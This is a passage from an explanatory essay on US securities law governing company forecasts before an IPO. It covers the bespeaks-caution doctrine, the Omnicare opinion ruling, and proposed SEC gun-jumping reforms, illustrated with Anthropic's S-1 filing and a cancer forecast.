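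A forecast without this protection can still be legal. Under the courts' own "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a forecast is not misleading if sufficient warnings accompany it. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that both public and private companies can use this doctrine. The warnings must address specific risks, and the Securities Law Blog advises against general ones that would be true of any company.

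Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts about 94 pages of warnings in Anthropic's prospectus filing of roughly 300 pages. A court judging a claim about medicine would still look for warnings that bear on medicine.

The words "I think" can also affect liability, because they mark a statement as opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still be misleading if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. Courts often dismiss claims based on very vague optimism because no reasonable investor would rely on it. No authority has publicly alleged that Amodei's statement broke the law.

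The SEC does not vouch for a company's forecasts either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy. Investors have to judge such claims for themselves, and they had a financial reason to care about this one. Experts cited in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) say drug discovery could be a lucrative business for Anthropic.

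Amanda Rose, a law professor, argued in a letter to the SEC that the exclusion for first share sales stops companies from publishing almost any of their managers' projections, which investors would find useful. Her argument is persuasive for sales forecasts, which investors can check within a year or two, but weaker for a cancer forecast, which they cannot check for a decade.

The SEC may soon give companies more freedom to speak before they sell shares. In May 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome changes to the "gun-jumping" rules, which restrict what companies can say while preparing to go public (Insurance Journal, *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs*, 2026). The rules are more than 20 years old, and Atkins argued that businesses now communicate very differently. Looser rules could let investors hear more from companies earlier, but would also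 leave more room for promises made without a prospectus's warnings.
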